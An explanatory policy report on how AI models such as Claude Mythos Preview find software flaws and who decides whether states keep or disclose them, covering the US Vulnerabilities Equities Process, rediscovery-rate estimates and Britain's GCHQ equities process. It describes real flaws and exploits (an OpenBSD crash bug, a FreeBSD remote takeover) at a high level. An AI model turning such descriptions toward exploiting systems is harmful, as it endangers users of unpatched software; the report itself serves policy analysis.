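# Who decides how states use frontier AI for cyber attack and defence

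## The decisions that shift the balance, and who can make them

Most governments break into foreign computer systems to steal secrets, disrupt an adversary or head off a threat, and they often get in through mistakes in ordinary software. Frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, can now find such mistakes quickly and cheaply. A newly found mistake is as useful to the software's maintainers as it is to a spy, so somebody has to choose whether to fix it or exploit it. Companies, intelligence agencies, military commands, presidents and ministries all make these choices, under rules that vary widely and that the public often cannot read.

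One such choice arose in early 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the flaw. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps still to fill. The code checked that the end of an acknowledged stretch of data was plausible, but it didn't check the start. An attacker could claim a starting point about two billion positions away, far enough for the arithmetic to overflow, and the machine would then treat the start as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It would delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone able to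 connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it repeatedly. The search that found the flaw took a thousand attempts and cost under $20,000.

Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw, and the developers repaired it. If an intelligence agency had found it first with the same model, it could have told the developers or kept the flaw secret as a way to knock OpenBSD machines off the network later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tried that model, Mythos, on Microsoft's software, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg and are cited in eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials did not say which flaws it had found, or whether the agency already knew of them.

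### Flaws, exploits and their uses

Until Anthropic reported it, the OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and that has no fix. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, count the United States among the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, which it built in part on flaws like these. Besides a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the flaw to gain access or cause an effect. Developing one can be easy or very hard. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit. Mythos also wrote a working exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave complete control of a file server to anyone who could reach it over the network, with no password.

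States want exploits for two broad purposes. Cyber espionage is covert access to computer systems to collect information. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys computer systems or the things they control, such as power stations. The OpenBSD flaw is useful only for effects operations, because crashing a machine doesn't give the attacker any of its information. The FreeBSD exploit could serve either purpose, because someone with complete control of a server can copy its files or erase them. The two operations may look the same to the victim until that final step.

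The ability to find software flaws is dual-use, meaning it serves both attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats cyber as the field where AI's dual-use nature is most evident. Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing repairs. A developer therefore cannot easily offer the defensive skill without the offensive one. Filters that refuse every request about hacking also block defenders, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*.

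### Why the balance depends on decisions

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, given the tools, skills and money each side has. Theory alone does not settle which side has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies expect AI to help attackers more in the near term. AI can readily reduce the steps and time an attacker needs to find a flaw and write an exploit, but a defender still has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and keep complicated systems running. Over a longer period, they think defenders could gain the advantage, because defenders can see all of their own systems and could have AI check them continuously.

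Carlini and colleagues reach a similar forecast from the history of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, some people feared that they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but today they are a mainstay of defence. The forecast comes from a company with a commercial interest in selling its model. Defenders also gained from fuzzing partly because people chose to fund projects such as OSS-Fuzz, which put substantial resources into testing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Bengio and colleagues likewise hold that the balance depends in part on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment.

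A newly found flaw helps defence only if the finder tells the maker, the maker writes a fix and users install it. Until then, the finder or anyone else who discovers it can use it to attack.

Many of the flaws that AI models find have yet to be reported or repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of repairs for 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied to a security mailing list the next day. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs for 629. The repaired share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these will turn out not to be real, since 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check. Outside security firms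 had confirmed another 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route, and Anthropic says that it lacks the capacity to pass on many of the rest. Nobody decided to keep those flaws for an attack, but until they are repaired, users of the software are no safer than if somebody had.

Repair can go faster. Microsoft researchers used AI to search for bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from 59 reports. The team also demonstrated eight exploits that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. But this was a small batch sent to a single project, so it is little evidence of how volunteers elsewhere would cope with thousands of reports.

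Releasing a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that still run the old code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos can turn flaws that are public but not yet widely repaired into exploits. Many organisations are slow to install repairs. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security breaches, which found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete repair had risen from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so organisations were already falling behind when it began.

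### Five decisions

Who can speed a flaw towards repair, or divert it to other uses? Five decisions recur, and different bodies can hold each of them.

By default, the company that built a model decides whether to release it. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release in April 2026. A head of government can intervene with an executive order, a ministry with export controls and a legislature with a statute, and a court may suspend any of these measures. By May the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight of AI models because of their effect on cybersecurity; Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, urged it to watch and learn for a while before settling on rigid rules. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. The National Academies doubt that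 restrictions on the leading models will hold for long as open-weight models spread.

When a model is not fully released, somebody has to choose who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026), most of which make or defend important software. A company can attach conditions to this kind of restricted access. Governments may press to influence who gets it and may also receive it themselves, and an intelligence agency or military command with access has its own aims. The head start from early access is short in any case. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May 2026 Microsoft meeting in which an engineering manager pleaded with staff to clear their backlog of flaws before 31 May, by which time the company assumed the rest of the world would have caught up.

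The next choice, whether to disclose a flaw, falls to whoever finds it, which could be a company, an independent researcher, an intelligence agency or a military command. A legislature can set rules for all of them. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a government procedure, to decide whether to disclose a flaw for repair or keep it for intelligence or military use. In January 2020 the NSA put a serious Windows flaw through the process and then told Microsoft, according to MIT Technology Review's *The NSA found a dangerous flaw in Windows*. Neither the agency nor the company had seen anyone exploit it. Such arrangements are less suited to a private company with a flaw-finding model. In *What's the best way to defend against AI hacking* (2026), the think tank CEPA says it is a fraught question who then decides whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw.

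Once flaws are disclosed to a software's maker, the maker also decides which to repair first, and governments that use the software depend on that decision. ProPublica found that in April 2026 alone, Mythos uncovered 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft software that businesses and governments use to manage documents. Microsoft planned to work through the critical flaws, then the important ones in August, and then some 300 of moderate severity. The internal documents did not mention low-severity flaws. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, warned that an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft stands by its ranking and says that chaining has long been part of how the industry assesses risk.

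A state usually decides for itself whether to approve a cyber operation. An intelligence agency or military command plans it, and a minister or the head of government may have to consent, depending on its purpose. A company whose model is used in the operation may have a say through its terms of use, though states can dispute those terms.

The NSA has conflicting roles. It collects foreign intelligence, which gives it a reason to keep flaws secret, but it also protects national security systems, which gives it a reason to have flaws repaired. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the NSA's director is also the general in charge of US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations. One officer can therefore have reasons to use the same flaw for spying or attack and to have it repaired to protect American networks.

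The authority that officer acts under can change which congressional committees learn of an operation and when, even if the exploit and the foreign server are the same. A covert action, in which an intelligence agency tries to influence conditions abroad while concealing the American role, generally requires a written finding by the president and prior notice to the intelligence committees. The Defense Department usually tells the armed services committees about secret military operations after they have begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, clandestine military cyber operations count as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert-action rules.

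The remaining question is who reviews the result and whether they can change anything. Section 394 requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the congressional defence committees on military cyber operations every quarter. Courts can rule if somebody brings a case, which is unlikely while nobody outside knows that an operation took place. Companies mostly design their own checks. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint for each flaw in its disclosure ledger. This string of characters reveals nothing by itself but lets outsiders confirm later that the published details match what the company recorded earlier, though it gives them no say in whether or how soon the company reports a flaw.

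### Four questions for every case

To compare one case with another, it helps to ask the same four questions each time:

1. Who decides?
2. On what legal basis?
3. By what criteria?
4. Who can check or reverse the decision?

Anthropic decided whether to report the OpenBSD flaw under its own disclosure policy, which prioritised flaws mainly by severity. Human reviewers could check that the flaw was real, and the developers chose what to do about it, but no outsider had a vote on whether to report it. The decision about the 2020 Windows flaw went through a process that includes the FBI, the CIA and several civilian departments as well as the NSA. Under executive policy, they weigh the nation's offensive needs against its defensive ones. The public could judge the outcome because the NSA announced it. If the agencies had kept the flaw secret, few people outside government would have known about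 the decision or been able to question it.

A body that can review a decision may not be able to reverse it. A committee that receives a briefing three months late can criticise an operation but cannot call it off. Some choices also cannot be undone. An agency that keeps a flaw secret can still disclose it next year, provided nobody else has used it in the meantime, but it cannot make the flaw secret again after disclosing it.

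## Keep or disclose a software flaw: the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is named for the "equities", or stakes, that agencies have in keeping a flaw secret or disclosing it. The CIA may want to use a flaw for spying, for example, while the Department of Energy worries about power companies that run the same software. The process is executive policy, and Gaudion (2024) points out in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* that no American or international law expressly forbids the government from keeping a flaw secret. Officials designed the process to weigh flaws one at a time, years before AI began to find them in bulk.

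### From a secret policy to a published charter

Part of the pressure for a process came from the NSA. Healey and Daniel recall that the agency's hackers found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers. The government wrote its first charter in 2010 and classified even the existence of the process. Agencies largely ignored the charter for the next three years. Michael Daniel, who later advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it did so internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

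The secrecy ended with Heartbleed, a flaw in a software library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Security researchers found it in 2014, two years after it entered the code. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw all along and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, ODNI revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. It described the process as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" but did not mention that agencies had failed to follow it for years.

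A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody outside them oversaw the results. In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter and an accompanying statement. *Document: Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces the statement. The old charter had emphasised the government's interests, but the new one says agencies should put the public's interest in secure systems first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter has no test for when an interest is overriding, so the participating agencies must judge this themselves.

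### How a flaw moves through the process

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It may come from a government employee, a contractor or a foreign partner. The steps are then as follows:

1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it. It must do this as soon as practicable, which is not a fixed deadline.
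2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five business days to claim an equity and to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a consensus.
5. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board takes up the flaw, and its members vote if they cannot agree.
6. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council.

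After a decision to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. After a decision to keep it, the board reviews it every year until somebody discloses or repairs it. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The members can also take a middle course by warning only selected organisations, restricting how agencies use the flaw or informing the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

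Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The CIA, the Defense Department (with the NSA and Cyber Command) and the Justice Department (with the FBI) have operational uses for flaws. The Departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury have mainly defensive, economic or diplomatic concerns, though Homeland Security also includes the Secret Service. The other two members are ODNI and the Office of Management and Budget. The White House cybersecurity coordinator directs the process under the 2017 text, and the NSA, which perhaps has the most to gain from keeping flaws, runs the secretariat.

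The charter's criteria are a list of questions, without weights or scores. On the defensive side, members ask how widely the product is used, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. To judge the case for keeping the flaw secret, they ask what it is worth for intelligence, military operations or criminal investigations, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would expose sources and methods. They also consider relations with industry and allies. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can answer the defensive questions well. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk of many flaws, because it cannot tell which resellers have built its code into medical devices, bank machines and other equipment.

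The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already have. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. The published charter refers to "partner agreements and sensitive operations" and leaves the details to a classified annex. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have withheld. Gaudion calls the exclusions "cavernous" and adds that agencies interpret the submission criteria inconsistently.

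### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without a password or any action by the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some of them had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The US government has never acknowledged its role, though Microsoft and others have traced the tool to the NSA.

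A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit. According to the same officials, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread between machines, encrypting files and demanding payment. The UK's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. NotPetya followed in June and destroyed data at companies around the world. Governments later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. Gaudion puts the combined losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars.

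The case shows how much damage a kept flaw can cause, and critics treat it as proof that agencies should not stockpile flaws. But the damage resulted from theft, and the thieves did not need to discover the flaw themselves. A repair had also been available for about two months when WannaCry struck. Earlier disclosure would have given users years to install it, although some would still have been slow, and NotPetya could also spread to repaired machines by using stolen passwords. The NSA would have lost a tool it valued highly. Nobody outside government can measure that loss, and there is no public record that the board ever considered the flaw.

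### What the public can count

The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), Jason Healey of Columbia University used such statements, budget figures and interviews to estimate how many zero-day vulnerabilities the government keeps. He concluded that it kept dozens, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands many experts assumed, and that it probably added fewer than ten a year. His estimate depends heavily on official statements that outsiders could not check, and it predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery by a decade.

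Congress considered writing the process into law but enacted only a reporting requirement. Every year ODNI must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number since repaired.

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the latest to become public, records 39 disclosures in two short paragraphs. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had reviewed in earlier years and reconsidered in the 2023 fiscal year. The number repaired is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Zetter notes that ODNI should have published appendices going back to 2018, and that this one came out only because Senator Ron Wyden released it.

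The 39 disclosures mean little without the number of flaws kept. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new flaws under review, agencies kept about three. If they were only half, agencies kept another 29. Both are consistent with the appendix, and neither includes the exempt flaws. The ten reconsidered flaws are harder to interpret. They would be a large part of a stockpile of a few dozen, so perhaps the stockpile had grown since Healey's estimate, or perhaps 2023 was an unusual year. ODNI does not say why the board disclosed them. If it did so because others had found them, they would be useful evidence of how long flaws stay secret.

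Wyden's office told Zetter that even the classified reports are not enough for proper oversight. The public also cannot see how often the agencies agree, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many decisions are made on appeal.

### How long a kept flaw stays secret

Much of the argument over keeping or disclosing a flaw depends on the rediscovery rate, the yearly probability that someone else finds a flaw that a government is keeping secret. Keeping a flaw that nobody else will ever find does the public little harm, as long as the agency prevents its theft. But if others are about to find the flaw, the agency gains a few months of use while everyone else remains exposed. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of this rate.

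For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied just over 200 zero-day exploits from a private group, dating from 2002 to 2016. They checked whether anyone had since made each flaw public, and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, counting those that disappeared when makers happened to rewrite the code. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The researchers found no characteristic that predicted which flaws would last, which makes it harder for a board to estimate the chance of rediscovery for each flaw.

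For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead collected more than 4,300 reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for cases where separate people had reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently at least twice within a year.

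Neither study measured a government's stockpile directly. RAND's sample is the closer match because it consisted of exploits that a skilled group had kept secret, but the researchers could see a rediscovery only if somebody published it. A foreign intelligence agency that finds the same flaw does not publish it, so RAND's figure of 5.7% is probably too low. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted private reports to software makers, which catches more rediscoveries. But the products they studied attract many researchers hunting for rewards, often with similar tools, and many of the flaws might never have made a usable exploit. Their figure may be too high for the obscure flaws that an agency would most like to keep.

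The difference matters more the longer a flaw is kept. If *p* is the yearly rediscovery rate, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. At 20%, the chance over three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The table below compares the two published figures with an illustrative rate of 50%, for a future in which AI makes rediscovery common.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | One flaw still secret after one year | One flaw still secret after three years | All of ten flaws still secret after one year |
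|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The board reviews each kept flaw once a year. If the yearly rate of rediscovery is 5.7%, someone else learns of about one flaw in eighteen between reviews. To hold the risk at that level, the board would have to review each flaw about every three months if the rate were 20%, and about every month if it were 50%.

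These figures assume that the rate is the same every year and for every flaw, and that flaws are discovered independently of one another. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others. If half the flaws in a stockpile had a yearly rate of 5% and half had 35%, the average would be 20%, but 57% of the flaws would still be secret after three years, compared with 51% in the table, because others would find the easy ones first, leaving mostly hard ones. The Android data fit this pattern. Researchers found about 20% of the flaws again within 90 days but only slightly more than 21% within 120. At a constant rate, they would have found about 60% again within a year.

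The formula also leaves out theft, and EternalBlue was stolen. If thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing a particular exploit, the three-year figure at RAND's rate would fall from 84% to 72%. RAND's data can't show how likely theft from a government agency is.

### What AI does to a case-by-case review

The first problem is the number of flaws AI can find. In a May 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Latta about coordinating the response to AI-discovered flaws, members of Congress noted that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of severe zero-days, and that more than 99% had no patch when the company announced them on 7 April. By November, Anthropic had sent open-source maintainers about 130 times as many reports as the VEP disclosed flaws in all of 2023. The comparison is rough because many of those reports were unchecked, but an intelligence agency running a similar model could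 produce more candidate flaws in a week than the board used to disclose in a year.

A thousand submissions could require as many as ten thousand agency responses, each due within five business days. A disputed flaw can take thirteen business days to reach the board, which normally meets once a month. While a flaw waits, the software's maker cannot start repairing it. Agencies might also hold findings back until an expert has confirmed them, and the charter sets no deadline for that. The criteria require officials to weigh intelligence against public safety. If AI also sorted the findings to reduce the delay, its ranking would give a score without showing how that judgement was made.

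Another weakness of reviewing flaws one at a time is that the board may keep four that look harmless alone but that an attacker could chain together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The growing number of flaws is not made up mostly of trivial bugs. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Agencies value such flaws most, and the public is most at risk when they are left open.

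AI probably also raises the rediscovery rate. Two people who study the same program may notice different things, but two teams that point the same model at the same code have a good chance of finding the same flaw. The tools are no longer confined to a few companies and agencies. A researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to find new flaws in real software, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. It is uncertain how far the rate has risen, because both 2017 studies predate these models and the 50% in the table is only an illustration. AI could also lower the rate. Once developers have used it to fix flaws in old code, the remaining flaws may be the ones that AI finds hard, and those could stay secret for a long time.

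The VEP does not govern companies, which are finding a growing share of flaws and set their own rules for disclosing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, currently gives makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that it will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. OpenAI has a five-stage plan under which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. When such a company finds a flaw that the NSA has been keeping, the company's deadline overrides the board's decision, though no one at the company knows that the board made one.

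A company may also share a flaw with the government before the maker has repaired it. The agency would then know about a zero-day, which should bring the flaw into the process unless the company shared it under an agreement that exempts it. The terms on which AI companies share findings with agencies could therefore determine whether the board sees them. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse described in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, coordinates repairs of AI-discovered flaws, which is a different task from deciding which ones agencies may keep.

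### Proposals for change, and the case for keeping some flaws

In September 2026 Healey and Daniel argued that the government must change how it retains software flaws for offensive operations, because AI will soon discover so many of them. Daniel oversaw the process under Obama, and Healey made the best-known estimate of the stockpile. In July, Healey warned in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that AI may bring back incidents in which one widespread flaw affects everybody. His example is SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program that led the investment bank where he worked to cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003. If such incidents return, keeping a flaw in popular software secret could do more harm, and others would be more likely to find it.

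Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, puts more emphasis on repair. The abstract of her article, reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), calls for faster fixes, large-scale coordination of updates and sustained investment in automated repair. These measures would help with the thousands of flaws that nobody is trying to keep and make each disclosure more useful, but they would not resolve what the NSA should do with a flaw it wants to keep. The security company Rapid7 asks for shared standards and independent verification across the AI companies' own programmes, which also concerns the private side of the problem.

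Congress has done only a little. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, has a section headed "Review of artificial intelligence security vulnerabilities under Vulnerabilities Equities Process". The heading seems to refer to flaws in AI systems themselves. Bringing those into the process would add to the board's work without addressing the volume of ordinary software flaws that AI discovers.

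Gaudion argued in 2024 that Congress, the courts and the press are poorly placed to police a secret stockpile of flaws, and that the inspector general of the intelligence community should audit it from inside the executive branch. Her proposal looks better suited to the problem now than when she wrote it. An auditor with clearance could count the exempt flaws, check whether agencies submit the flaws they should, and measure how often others rediscover those the government keeps. The audit would replace the 2017 studies with data on the actual stockpile. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, not order the board to disclose a flaw, and the public might see only a summary.

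The best-known official defence of keeping some flaws predates the AI flood. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit who was White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, wrote when the charter came out that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). He considered weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government. According to Gaudion, most commentators agree that intelligence and law enforcement agencies need some flaws, though a minority question how useful they are. Investigators who can use existing flaws to get around encryption also have less reason to demand that companies deliberately weaken their products, which would make everyone less safe.

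AI gives supporters of keeping flaws secret another argument. If software contains a nearly endless supply of flaws, disclosing one barely reduces the number that attackers can use, and makers who are months behind on repairs may not fix it soon anyway. But that abundance also weakens the argument, because an agency can easily replace a disclosed flaw and so gives up less by disclosing it. The strongest case for keeping a flaw is therefore narrow. It applies when few people in friendly countries use the product, an important target does, and the flaw is hard enough to find that AI models in other hands are unlikely to find it. For a flaw in Windows or a common web server, faster rediscovery favours disclosure, or at least a review every month or so.

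The administration could make such changes without Congress. The government has not published a revised charter since November 2017, and the published text predates the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created in 2018 to lead the defence of civilian networks. Agencies may no longer follow the 2017 text in every detail, because a president can change the policy in secret. The law requires notice to the intelligence committees but gives them no veto. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it.

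## How Britain, China and the European Union handle the same choices

In the United States, the agencies that might use a security flaw help decide whether to keep it secret. Britain has a similar arrangement, but an office led by a judge inspects the decisions. China's published rules apply to companies, which must tell the government about flaws in their products within two days. The European Union (EU) also regulates companies, but lets member states decide which flaws their intelligence agencies may keep secret.

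### Britain's equities process

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, intercepts communications and breaks into foreign systems. It also contains the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps to defend British networks. In November 2018 GCHQ published the process by which it decides whether to disclose a flaw or, in its word, "retain" it. Three bodies take part, according to the description that Tech Monitor reproduces:

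- The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC.
- The Equity Board adds representatives of other departments as required. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC.
- The Equities Oversight Committee, under the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process works and advises the chief executive on decisions that the board passes up.

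In exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary, the minister responsible for the agency.

GCHQ presumes that it should disclose a flaw and keeps it secret only for "a clear and overriding national security benefit". Officials consider whether anyone could repair the flaw, what intelligence it could yield and how much GCHQ relies on it. They also estimate how likely others are to find and exploit it, which industries it exposes, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, added that disclosure can sometimes make a product's users less safe. This could happen if the maker cannot repair the product, because disclosure would then mostly help attackers. GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats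 from global community*. The American board reviews the flaws it keeps secret just as often, so faster rediscovery is a problem for both countries.

Britain's process differs most clearly from the American one in the role it gives defenders. The head of the NCSC has the final say in most British cases, while the NSA runs the American secretariat. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* compares the British arrangement to giving the FBI the key role in the American process. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the NCSC's chief executive at the time was also a GCHQ director. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from a group of technology companies, objects that nearly all the decision-makers seem to come from the intelligence community. GCHQ had not named the other departments that might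 sit on the board.

One disclosure suggests that defenders can prevail. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of many older Windows machines over a network without a password. Microsoft considered it serious enough to patch even Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, suggests that GCHQ may have found the flaw and reported it at once, used it until an adversary obtained it, or caught somebody else using it. Weaver thinks that all three would reflect well on the agency, but only the first would show that it had given up a valuable secret tool without being forced to. GCHQ has not said which explanation is true.

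### The judge who inspects the process

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, oversees how British public bodies use surveillance and hacking powers. GCHQ's director asked the commissioner to review the equities process as well. The commissioner did so voluntarily until regulations made it a statutory duty on 8 December 2022, according to *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office (IPCO).

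Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched a meeting of the Equity Board, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. They found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but they questioned how far it assessed the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. That combined risk matters more now that AI can find many small flaws for an attacker to chain together. IPCO also wanted closer ministerial oversight and expected GCHQ to send the Foreign Secretary an annual report on the process.

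By January 2022 the inspectors were satisfied that GCHQ was recording well-reasoned decisions with supporting evidence. GCHQ runs the process for all public authorities, and the inspectors were less sure about how it dealt with flaws that other authorities find or acquire. The commissioner asked about this in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*.

SecurityWeek doubted in 2018 that the commissioner could play an active part, because the law forbids the office to jeopardise an intelligence operation. The inspections show that the office can examine individual decisions and press for changes, which is close to what Gaudion proposes for an American inspector general. But it cannot order GCHQ to disclose a flaw, and its published findings on the process omit the number of flaws GCHQ keeps. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists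 the equities process among the tasks added since 2017 without extra funding. The Home Secretary then cut the office's 2025/26 budget by about 4%, to £15.31 million, and the commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

Parliament has its own check, the Intelligence and Security Committee. GCHQ wrote to it in late 2022 about an incident that had led to a decision under the equities process. The published account, quoted in The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges*, is so heavily redacted that it shows only that GCHQ felt it had "no option" but to act on a cyber-security risk. The committee considers its own powers too weak. In December 2025 its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) welcomed the first steps to address the "long-standing inadequacy" of the committee's resources and remit.

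### Who approves a British hacking operation

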